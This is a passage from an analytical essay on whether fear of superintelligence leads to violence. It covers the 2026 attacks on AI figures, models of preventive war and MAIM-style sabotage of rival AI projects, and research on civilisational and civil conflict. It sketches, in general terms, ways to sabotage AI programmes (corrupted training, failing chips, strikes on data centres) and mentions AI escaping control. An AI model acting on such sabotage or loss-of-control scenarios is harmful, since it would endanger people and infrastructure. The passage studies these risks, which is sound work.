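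His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, has accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* also reports that she said he has autism and a history of mental illness. At a hearing on 8 July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets a defendant get treatment instead of being prosecuted, but the defence wasn't pursuing it at that point. The court had set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

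Both accounts of his motive may be partly true. A person can be psychotic and also sincerely believe that AI will kill everyone, as many people without mental illness do. The Soufan Center thinks his online posts show a progression from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction to support for martyrdom. If illness explains the last stage, his case is weak evidence of what others with the same fear will do.

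It isn't certain that he acted alone. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), police have been trying to identify a young woman who rang his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and they suspect she may have been a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing about the attack could have made it. Even if she did help, two people would be far too few to count as an organised force.

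### What the participants said they wanted

Sorting these incidents by stated motive gives a rough idea of how many concern superintelligence. The motives below come from what participants wrote or told reporters. Where they gave no reason, the motive is listed as "unknown", even if it is easy to guess.

| Date | Incident | Level | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Protests against xAI's data centre in Memphis | Lawful protest | Pollution; anger at Elon Musk's politics |
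| 6 April 2026 | Shots fired into Ron Gibson's house | Attack on a person's home | Opposition to data centres, for unknown reasons |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home and attempted arson at OpenAI | Alleged attempt to kill | Human extinction |
| July 2026 | Balloons of acid thrown at a planned Microsoft site | Damage to property | Unknown, though the group campaigns on climate |
| 10 August 2026 | Students occupy OpenAI's Washington office | Unlawful but peaceful protest | Opposition to AI, for unknown reasons |
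| Night before 16 September 2026 | Windows broken at Mila and another company | Damage to property | Opposition to data centres, for unknown reasons |
| 16 September 2026 | Protest outside the Montreal summit | Protest, with clashes | Land, water and power; surveillance and war; climate; risks from advanced AI |

Fear of extinction is the stated motive in only one of the seven incidents, but that incident is the most serious and the only one in which prosecutors allege an intent to kill. Risks from advanced AI are one motive among several at the Montreal protest. Opponents of superintelligence were therefore not behind most of the incidents, but the record does not support treating them as harmless.

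The table is only a selection of incidents that reached the news, so the proportions could easily differ in a full record. A second coder might also disagree with some entries. Gibson's attacker named a target but gave no reason, and "no data centers" could come from someone worried about house prices, electricity bills, surveillance or the end of the world. Coding the shooting as a land dispute would be a reasonable guess, but it would make the record look clearer than it is.

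Jobs don't appear in the last column, although they feature prominently in the online threats. People who threaten violence and people who commit it may have different reasons, which would make attacks harder to predict from online posts.

### Research on anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines: The Rise of Anti-Technology Extremism*, finds three themes in the modern history of resistance to technology. The Soufan Center summarises them as threats to people's livelihoods, threats to their social ties and connection with nature, and threats to existence itself, from technologies that seem fundamentally incompatible with humanity. The first theme fits the warnings about jobs, and the third fits the document in the Altman case. People can hold all three fears at once, so the themes describe grievances better than they classify people.

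Lubrano also traces hostility to technology through three violent movements: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) that these movements disagree about why technology should go, but all see it as a single "mega-machine" that they must dismantle completely. GNET also distinguishes people whose final aim is to destroy technology, or one kind of it such as AI, from people in other extremist movements who borrow anti-technology themes.

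These extremists do not fit de Garis's Terran category well. A Terran would forbid artilects but could keep hospitals, aircraft and ordinary computers. Someone who wants to bring down the whole industrial system would regard such a person as part of the problem. An eco-fascist and an anarchist might both attack a data centre, but they seem unlikely to fight in the same army.

GNET also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is a reason to take the fear seriously, but the association could exist because some people are more fearful and more tolerant of violence in general. Also, very few people who tell researchers that violence can be justified ever commit it.

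The Soufan Center has a fairly good forecasting record. Its November 2025 brief warned that online threats of sabotage might soon be carried out offline, and the two April attacks followed within six months. The brief gave no probability, and its warning concerned data centres and companies, while both attackers chose people's homes. But it did better than a forecast based on camps would have, because it expected attackers to have a confusing mixture of personal, economic and ideological motives.

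Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose CTC Sentinel study the May brief summarises, argues that AI spreads decisions across so many people and systems that nobody seems responsible for the harm. As prominent executives improve their security, he argues, attackers may turn to local officials, who have little protection and whose decisions make an abstract technology concrete. The Gibson shooting looks like an example, but it happened four days before the attack on Altman, so it can't have been a reaction to any security added after that attack. Executives may already have tightened their security after a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. The simpler explanation is that Gibson's attacker was angry about a local data centre.

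Much of this research relies on a small number of selected, recent cases. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) sensibly considers the attacks so far alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. That history can provide examples of causes that faded after a few attacks as well as causes that grew.

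### Who counts as an extremist

Critics of such records object that police and companies help to create them. If police and companies treat opposition to AI as a security threat, they will watch opponents more closely, record more of their activity and describe it in more alarming terms. A researcher who counts those records will then find an apparent rise in extremism that is partly a result of closer monitoring. Krištopaitytė (2026) gives this concern some support, reporting in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building its own system to monitor activism against the industry.

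Arrest figures are a poor measure of how serious a conflict is. Removing 13 students from an office produces 13 arrests, while the Altman attack produced one, so a chart of arrests would make the occupation look 13 times as serious. Arrests would also rise if councils became quicker to call the police, even if protesters behaved the same way.

Legal labels can also mislead. The "firearm" in the federal charge against Moreno-Gama is the incendiary device, because American law counts such devices as firearms. A researcher who coded only the charges might record a gun attack that never happened. Coding what people did and said, as far as witnesses, video or documents can establish it, avoids this error and keeps a student's sit-in out of the same category as a firebombing. Some bias remains, because the police also decide which documents to release.

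The record could also understate threats and attacks. Officials who receive threats may keep quiet to avoid encouraging others, and companies may not want to publicise weaknesses in their security.

Most protest groups appear to reject violence. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and had posted regularly on its chat server. According to The Soufan Center, that group and many others distanced themselves from the attack and from violent protest. They have a practical reason to do so, since an attack makes their cause look dangerous and gives opponents an excuse to ignore it.

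The rejection of violence may not be unanimous. Worrall (2026), in *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence*, writes about activists who fear human extinction. The quotation in his title suggests that somebody doubts nonviolence, but a headline on a partisan blog is only a lead. People also disagree about what counts as violence, since many activists who would never hurt anyone think that damaging property is legitimate. A group's statement is a guide to its policy, but not everyone on its chat server will necessarily follow it.

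### Comparison with de Garis's forecast

De Garis predicted that opponents would assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories before any wider war. The alleged attempt on Altman's life closely matches this prediction. If prosecutors are right, a man who feared extinction decided to kill the head of a leading AI company and urged others to do the same, which is the reasoning de Garis attributed to Terrans more than twenty years earlier. The damage in Montreal is a weaker match because it was minor and the vandals' reasons are unclear.

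Other parts of the record don't fit de Garis's forecast. He expected political parties to form around artilects before the killing started, but the April attacks came before any such party existed. None of these attackers is known to have belonged to an organised Terran force with leaders, money and weapons. His war requires two sides prepared to kill, but these incidents show no sign of Cosmists attacking their opponents. He also didn't foresee that local officials would become targets, or that so much of the anger would be about water, electricity and noise.

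The Soufan Center found some messages supporting the Altman attacker, but far fewer than for the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. If a large Terran camp had been waiting for someone to attack first, there would probably have been more of these messages.

A few matches with de Garis's predictions do little to confirm the later steps in his sequence, because attacks like these are also likely if he is wrong. Angry people occasionally attack executives and politicians over many issues, and the killing of an insurance executive didn't lead to a civil war over health care. Suppose someone gave his whole sequence a 1% chance beforehand, and thought such attacks 95% likely if he was right and 80% likely if he was wrong. Seeing the attacks should raise the 1% to only about 1.2%. Even if they thought attacks only 20% likely if he was wrong, their estimate should stay below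 5%.

Developments that are unlikely unless he is right would be much stronger evidence. One example would be an armed group that recruited from the wider movement, attacked repeatedly and kept going after arrests. Others would be sympathisers in the police or the army, or supporters of superintelligence arming themselves in response.

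## Models of war between states over superintelligence

De Garis had trouble explaining where his Terrans would get an army. Forecasts of war between governments don't have this problem, because governments already have armies. In them, a government attacks because it expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless, whatever its citizens think about humanity's place in the universe.

### Why a state might attack early

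Two governments that agree about who would probably win a war could divide what they are disputing accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why such bargains fail. Governments conceal their strength and bluff about it, so they may disagree about who would win. They may also be unable to guarantee that they will keep a bargain once they have become stronger. Robert Powell developed the second reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. This is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

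Suppose a front-runner and a laggard in AI are bargaining over something worth 1 in total, of which 0.1 is in the present and 0.9 in the future. If the laggard attacks now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning everything, and it loses 0.2 by fighting. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

If the laggard waits, the front-runner's superintelligence will cut the laggard's chance of winning a later war to 0.1. That war would cost the laggard 0.2 of whatever was left, more than it could expect to win, so the front-runner would not need to concede anything to prevent it. Even if the front-runner gave up everything today, the laggard would get only 0.1, so it does better by attacking now. The front-runner might sincerely promise to share later, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

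If waiting instead cuts the laggard's later chance only to 0.45, a later war would be worth 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 of the future, and the front-runner would have to concede at least that much to prevent one. If the front-runner concedes everything today, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, which is more than 0.3, so peace can hold.

The tipping point is a later chance of about 0.42, so quite a small decline is enough to cause war in this example. But the result depends heavily on how much fighting reduces the laggard's payoff. If war reduced it by 0.4, attacking now would be worth only 0.1. The laggard could get that much from a total concession today, so it would have no reason to attack however weak it expected to become. A nuclear war might reduce the payoff by much more than 0.4.

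In practice, the laggard wouldn't know what superintelligence would do. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning stays at 0.5 unless the front-runner gains a decisive strategic advantage, in which case it falls to 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.37 without such an advantage and 0.1 with one. If war costs 0.2, the laggard does better by attacking when it thinks a decisive advantage is more than about 26% likely. So of two governments with identical values, one that puts the probability at 20% waits and one that puts it at 40% attacks.

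### A race with three endings

Amadori and colleagues, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), apply similar reasoning to a race between superpowers. They assume that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and they concentrate on scenarios in which AI takes over AI research and the front-runner keeps pulling away, as the dominance doctrine expects. A single factor then determines a country's military prospects, namely how good its best AI is at AI research. The superpowers therefore race to superintelligence, and the race ends in one of three ways:

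- one superpower achieves permanent dominance over all the others;
- a superpower loses control of its AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power;
- a laggard attacks the front-runner's AI programme, which starts a major war.

The third ending depends on whether the laggard can tell that it is losing. If AI progress is easy to predict, or the front-runner fails to hide its work, the laggard will eventually realise that it is going to lose and has one last chance to prevent it. This is the worked example in which the laggard has a very low chance of winning later.

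Countries that aren't superpowers can do little in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment or chips, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to retaliate against dangerous AI development, but it would be hard to define exactly what would trigger retaliation, and carrying out the threat would be catastrophic. Such countries may resort to a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids war and then respects their sovereignty. A country whose voters all opposed superintelligence might therefore support a superpower's attempt to build it.

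The forecast depends heavily on the speed of progress. If a laggard follows the same path as the front-runner three months later, and AI capabilities double every six months, the front-runner will always be about 1.4 times as capable, which is hardly decisive. If capabilities double every week, it will be about 8,000 times as capable. In either case, a laggard that can steal the front-runner's models may not be behind for long. Amadori and colleagues say they can't offer detailed forecasts if progress levels off before AI can decide a war between superpowers, but they warn that weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons.

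### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace. They propose that superpowers are already in a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

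The saboteurs could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training of a model or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack data centres or nearby power plants, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with missiles. As a last resort, they could widen hostilities or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect itself by moving its data centres underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

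In the worked case, the laggard can use sabotage to keep its later chance of winning near 0.5. It would lose much less by launching a cyberattack that sets the front-runner back by a year than by going to war, so it has no need to invade if it trusts the cyberattack to work. But the front-runner can retaliate, and each side may misjudge how far the other will go. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want superpowers to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

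Their call for inspections seems to conflict with the model of Amadori and colleagues, in which a laggard attacks because it can see what the front-runner is doing. Inspections probably make an attack less likely if they show that a data centre only runs chatbots, but more likely if they reveal an AI that is rapidly improving itself. They are therefore most useful to states that are willing to hold back from building such an AI.

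*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious about sabotage. It makes stability conditional on each side being able to see and disable the other's projects, though countries could improve both abilities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that such deterrence works only if key decision-makers already believe in it. A general who has never heard of MAIM might treat a cyberattack on a data centre as the start of a war. They also expect any such regime to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs to build dangerous AI. However, they think the risk of escalation is also high in an unrestrained race, so that risk is not a decisive objection to sabotage.

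Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and gives each a probability, using the case in which the United States is ahead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

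Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM works as its proponents expect. The same figures imply a probability of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. This outcome need not lead to world war, because the United States might continue its work under better protection without hitting back. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can find the logic of deterrence fairly convincing and still expect it to fail most of the time.

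The second premise looks especially uncertain because AI progress may have no obvious threshold. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas the United States could keep adding slightly more computing power without giving China a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that ambiguity can also deter, since Russian pilots stay cautious without knowing exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. That seems right for cautious pilots and governments, but a front-runner that believed it was about to win might be more willing to test what its rivals would tolerate.

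### Racing or holding back

Other models concern why governments would race at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses Americans who want a national project to build superintelligence before China does. The argument for this project assumes that superintelligence will give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and show that they also make the race dangerous, because a rational Chinese government would regard the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it.

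The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could also try to keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. China might also refrain from attacking if it expected to win the race, but then the race would have to be close and the United States could lose. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

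They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident the other would. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In their basic game, two countries decide at the same time whether to develop general AI at a normal pace or to accelerate and neglect safety. Exactly one country develops it first and receives a larger payoff than the other, but accelerating produces a riskier AI.

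An example with invented numbers shows how the two dilemmas are related. Suppose the first country to develop general AI gets 10 and the other gets 4. Each has a 50% chance of being first if they make the same choice, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. An AI that a country has rushed to build also does some expected harm to both. Each country's expected payoff is then:

| Harm from a rushed AI | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Hold back alone |
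|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.8 | −3 | −2.8 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it. When the harm is 3, the countries face a trust dilemma. Each does best to hold back if the other does the same, so reliable inspections might be enough to keep both from accelerating. When the harm is 10, each country should hold back even if the other doesn't. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a harm of 2.25, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other country does at a harm of 9. Which dilemma governments face therefore depends on how dangerous they think a rushed AI would be.

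Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same three situations and a fourth, in which a front-runner pauses for safety while a laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Governments are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because open letters and opinion polls show growing public fear of losing control of AI. But governments make the decision in their model, and public fear is only indirect evidence of how worried governments are. Two of the seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

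Neither RAND's basic game nor the one by Roussel and colleagues includes the option of attacking a rival. The games help explain why governments might race, but they can't show whether a losing government would go to war. The omission matters because fear of losing control gives a government a reason to stop its own programme, but also a reason to attack a rival that refuses to stop.

### Would superintelligence decide a war?

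Fearon, whose 1995 article explains how a shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI will shift power enough to do so. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country with nuclear weapons will remain extremely dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the far richer and better-armed United States can't safely overthrow its government. A superpower that AI made much richer than its rival would face the same difficulty.

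To escape nuclear retaliation, the stronger state would need to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A surprise attack would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The rival could also deploy decoys, keep its submarines in lakes and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Missile defence would have to work against weapons that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop someone from smuggling in a bomb, as criminals already smuggle drugs.

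If Fearon is right, the laggard in the worked case keeps much of its bargaining power after falling behind, because it can still threaten terrible damage. The laggard then has less reason to attack early, and the front-runner has less to gain from racing. Fearon concedes that better AI could make governments more afraid of a surprise attack during a crisis, even if a deliberate one remains unlikely.

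His argument is strongest against AI that designs better weapons. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers reliable mind control fanciful. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is fair, but if nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do, nobody can be sure whether it would overcome nuclear weapons.

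Rendall and colleagues have their own doubts about preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over data centres that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status the United States and China already dispute.

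Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities, because a government can start a war over an advantage that would never have materialised. He advises a front-runner not to exaggerate its AI's military potential, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate in order to attract investment.

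### What leaders believe

The probability of preventive war in these models depends on how leaders expect AI to change the balance of power, what they can observe of their rivals, and how much harm they think a war would do them. Their preferences about whether humanity builds superintelligence, merges with it or avoids it have no direct effect. Two governments with the same preference may still fight, either because both want to build it and each fears that the other will get there first, or because both want to prohibit it and each suspects the other of running a secret programme.

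A typology can help predict war if it sorts leaders by what they expect superintelligence to do. The three doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement are a reasonable start. Two governments that expect AI to leave the military order much as it is have no reason to fight a preventive war over it. If both expect the leader in AI to dominate the other, either may attack when it falls behind. If one expects extinction and the other thinks its own AI is harmless, the first may attack while the second sees no cause for alarm. Amadori and colleagues warn that governments may not find out which doctrine is right until their relations are too bad for them to cooperate.

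However, the doctrines omit whether a lagging state believes it could catch up, which makes a big difference to how it acts. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts people who think rivals can quickly imitate a breakthrough with those who think catching up will become slower and more expensive. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first but expects to copy it soon afterwards has little reason to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer copying, and might even welcome American progress because it would give them more to steal.

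Outsiders know little about which of these beliefs the leaders in Washington and Beijing hold. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could equally express the dominance doctrine or an ordinary wish to lead an important industry, and Trump's own government uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI, but its recommendation doesn't show what a president would risk a war for.

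The evidence about China is no clearer. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Delaney, influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to it. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. In both China and the United States, a company's ambitions are weak evidence of its government's beliefs.

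Leaders may also be undecided, which gives their rivals some chance to influence them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade other countries that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage over them. It concludes that this would be very difficult if they were already confident that the United States would do so, but more promising if they were unsure. One possible method Delaney mentions is training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. In the earlier example, reassurance that lowered a laggard's estimate of the danger from 30% to 20% would be enough to prevent an attack, even if nobody in either country changed their mind about whether to build superintelligence.

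## What conflict research shows about forecasting from group divisions

Forecasts of conflict based on typologies start with citizens rather than governments. The inference is that people who disagree deeply about something important will eventually fight. Nobody can test this on superintelligence yet, but political scientists have tested it on religion, language, ethnicity and wealth, which are much older divisions.

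### Huntington's civilisations

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the forecast that most closely parallels de Garis's. In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), he predicted that culture would replace ideology and economics as the main source of conflict after the Cold War, and that "the principal conflicts of global politics" would be between nations and groups from different civilisations. He recognised seven to nine civilisations, including the Western, Islamic, Hindu, Orthodox and Sinic (Chinese). Like de Garis, he sorted humanity into a few large groups and thought the differences between them were too deep for compromise.

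It is easy to list wars that fit this forecast, but Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006), in *Identity and Conflict*, explain why such a list proves little. They counted disputes after the Second World War in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. About 63% of these were between states from different civilisations, which sounds like support for Huntington. But 84% of all pairs of states come from different civilisations, so disputes between civilisations were rarer than chance would suggest:

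| | Pairs in dispute, counted yearly | All pairs, counted yearly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different civilisations | 1,708 | 430,613 | 0.40% |
| Same civilisation | 982 | 81,170 | 1.21% |

The rate was three times as high within civilisations. This doesn't mean that a shared culture causes conflict, because states in the same civilisation are often neighbours, and neighbours have borders to argue about and armies that can reach each other. A fair test has to compare pairs of states that are similar in these other respects. Researchers often use logistic regression, which estimates

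ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bD + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a pair of states has a conflict in a given year, and D is 1 if they belong to different civilisations and 0 if they don't. The Xs are the variables the researcher holds constant, such as a shared border. If Huntington is right, b should be positive.

Three early tests found no such effect. *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?* (Russett, Oneal and Cox 2000) controlled for borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and economic ties. *Clear and Present Strangers* (Henderson and Tucker 2001) used data going back to 1816 and tested three periods separately. *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?* (Chiozza 2002) used a version of logistic regression that corrects for the rarity of conflict.

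| Test | Conflicts counted | Years | Pairs from different civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russett and colleagues | Military disputes between states | 1950–92 | No more likely to have a dispute |
| Henderson and Tucker | Wars between states | 1816–1992 | Less likely to fight before 1946; no significant difference in 1946–88 or 1989–92 |
| Chiozza | International conflicts, including some without violence | 1946–97 | No more likely to have a conflict, even after the Cold War |

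Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied that his forecast was about the world after the Cold War, whereas the Cold War made up well over 90% of the period Russett and colleagues had studied. This complaint was fair, and it partly applies to the other two tests too. Henderson and Tucker's last period covers only four years, too short to reveal much about anything as rare as war. However, Russett and colleagues had also found that disputes between civilisations became less common as the Cold War waned, the opposite of what Huntington's theory suggests.

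Later studies covered more years. Henderson, in *Not letting evidence get in the way of assumptions*, examined armed conflicts inside states up to 1999 and found that many of the ethnic and religious ones were within a single civilisation. Neumayer and Plümper (2009), in *International terrorism and the clash of civilizations*, found no general change in the pattern of international terrorism when the Cold War ended. But Gokmen (2019), in *Clash of civilizations demystified*, supports Huntington, finding that states from different civilisations were more likely to come into conflict before and after the Cold War, though not during it. Gokmen also found that language differences mattered most after the Cold War, although Huntington had considered religion the most important part of a civilisation.

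Most of the evidence is therefore against Huntington, but the question isn't entirely settled. Even if he was right, a difference in civilisation would be a weak predictor of conflict. Suppose it raised a pair of states' yearly risk of a dispute by half, from 0.4% to 0.6%. Of every 1,000 such pairs, 994 would still have no dispute that year.

### How coding changes the answer

The share of conflicts that cross a division depends on how researchers define the division. Che (2019), in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, studied armed conflicts from 1989 to 2015, including those between governments and rebels. When Che assigned rebels to the civilisation of the country they lived in, 6.9% of the conflicts (counted yearly) were between civilisations. When he instead asked whether at least one side in the same conflicts described the other as culturally different, the share rose to 60.1%.

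The second definition may describe the wars better, since the Nigerian government and the jihadists of Boko Haram don't see themselves as one culture. But it can't be used for forecasting, because it relies on how the two sides described each other once they were enemies. Che's regressions didn't support Huntington under either definition, although they included only pairs that had fought at some point in the period. The regressions can therefore help show when enemies fight, but not why some groups become enemies and others don't.

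The results also depend on how researchers count participants. Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2010), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Apart?*, repeated Chiozza's test for wars alone and got much the same result. But when they counted every state that intervened and extended the period to 2005, the share of warring pairs from different civilisations rose substantially. If ten Western states invade one Muslim country, counting every intervening state adds ten pairs to the total instead of one.

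Gartzke and Gleditsch suspect that the conflicts Huntington wanted to explain influenced his categories. He put Catholics and Protestants together in the West, although they had fought each other for generations, and put Orthodox Christians in a separate civilisation while Catholic Croats were fighting Orthodox Serbs. Someone classifying attitudes toward superintelligence could make the same mistake by naming a camp after an attacker's beliefs only once an attack has happened.

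One of Huntington's forecasts was specific enough to compare with a rival forecast. In his 1996 book on the clash of civilisations, he noted that theorists who focus on states and their security saw a real danger of war between Russia and Ukraine. Based on his own approach, he thought such a war was less likely because both countries are mainly Orthodox, and he pointed instead to the risk that Ukraine would split in two. Russia's seizure of Crimea and support for separatists in eastern Ukraine in 2014 partly fit his forecast, but its full-scale invasion in 2022 fits the rival forecast much better.

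### Motive and opportunity in civil wars

A war between Cosmists and Terrans inside one country would be a civil war, and group divisions have also been poor predictors of civil wars. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, identified 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and killed at least 1,000 people each. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population were better predictors. Fearon and Laitin don't deny that ethnic hatred and other grievances motivate rebels, but they argue that grievances are too common to distinguish countries that have civil wars from those that don't.

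They counted 1.92 new wars for every 100 country-years (one country observed for one year). That base rate covers the whole world, but de Garis's war would presumably begin in countries that build advanced AI, most of which are rich and well policed. Of the 114 wars that were not anticolonial, only two were in the West. If the West has about 20 countries, its rate was roughly 0.2 per 100 country-years, a tenth of the world average.

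Fearon and Laitin also argue that a civil war may need only a small number of people with intense grievances, as long as the government is too weak to stop them. A survey that finds few violent Terrans therefore can't by itself rule out a war. Someone worried about war should pay at least as much attention to the state of the police and army, particularly if AI could weaken them.

In *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) used data on 79 civil wars from 1960 to 1999 to compare how well opportunity and grievance predict whether a civil war will start in a given country within five years. Their opportunity models used factors such as income, schooling, economic growth and dependence on exports of raw materials, which rebels can loot. Their grievance models used ethnic and religious divisions, political repression and inequality. They measured fit by pseudo-R², which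 is 0 for a model that does no better than giving every case the same risk and approaches 1 for a perfect model. The opportunity models scored between 0.22 and 0.25, and the grievance models between 0.11 and 0.17.

The opportunity model performed better than the grievance model, but Collier and Hoeffler couldn't discard grievance altogether, because in their formal comparison each model added something to the other. Their measures are also ambiguous. Poverty could indicate opportunity, because a poor young man has less to lose by joining a rebellion, or grievance, because he may be angry about being poor.

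*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) argues that these studies measured the wrong kind of inequality. In two hypothetical countries, half the people earn $10,000 and the other half earn $30,000. In the first, northerners and southerners are equally likely to be rich, while in the second every northerner is rich and every southerner is poor. The usual measure of inequality between individuals, the Gini coefficient, is 0.25 in both countries, although only southerners in the second have a reason to blame the north.

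Cederman and colleagues combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. In highly unequal societies, groups much richer or poorer than the national average were more likely to fight than groups near the average. In *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch then built country-level measures of inequality and political discrimination between groups. Models using these measures predicted civil wars better than conventional models did, even on data not used to fit the models, which is a much harder test than explaining wars already in the sample.

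It also matters whether divisions coincide. In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (2012), political scientists Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. If an ethnic group contains rich and poor people from several regions and religions, a rebel leader who appeals to one of these identities will put off people who care more about another. This correlation might partly reflect other differences between countries, but it fits the evidence on group inequality well.

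These findings suggest that grievances do matter when they follow the boundaries of existing groups. Views on superintelligence currently cut across party lines, and nobody has shown that they closely follow region, religion or ethnicity. Superintelligence could still raise the risk of civil war if its benefits went mainly to one region or ethnic group. The people who lost out might then rebel even if they had no opinion about whether humans should remain the dominant species, and a forecaster who asked only about Cosmists and Terrans would miss them.

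### Why a real cause can be a poor predictor

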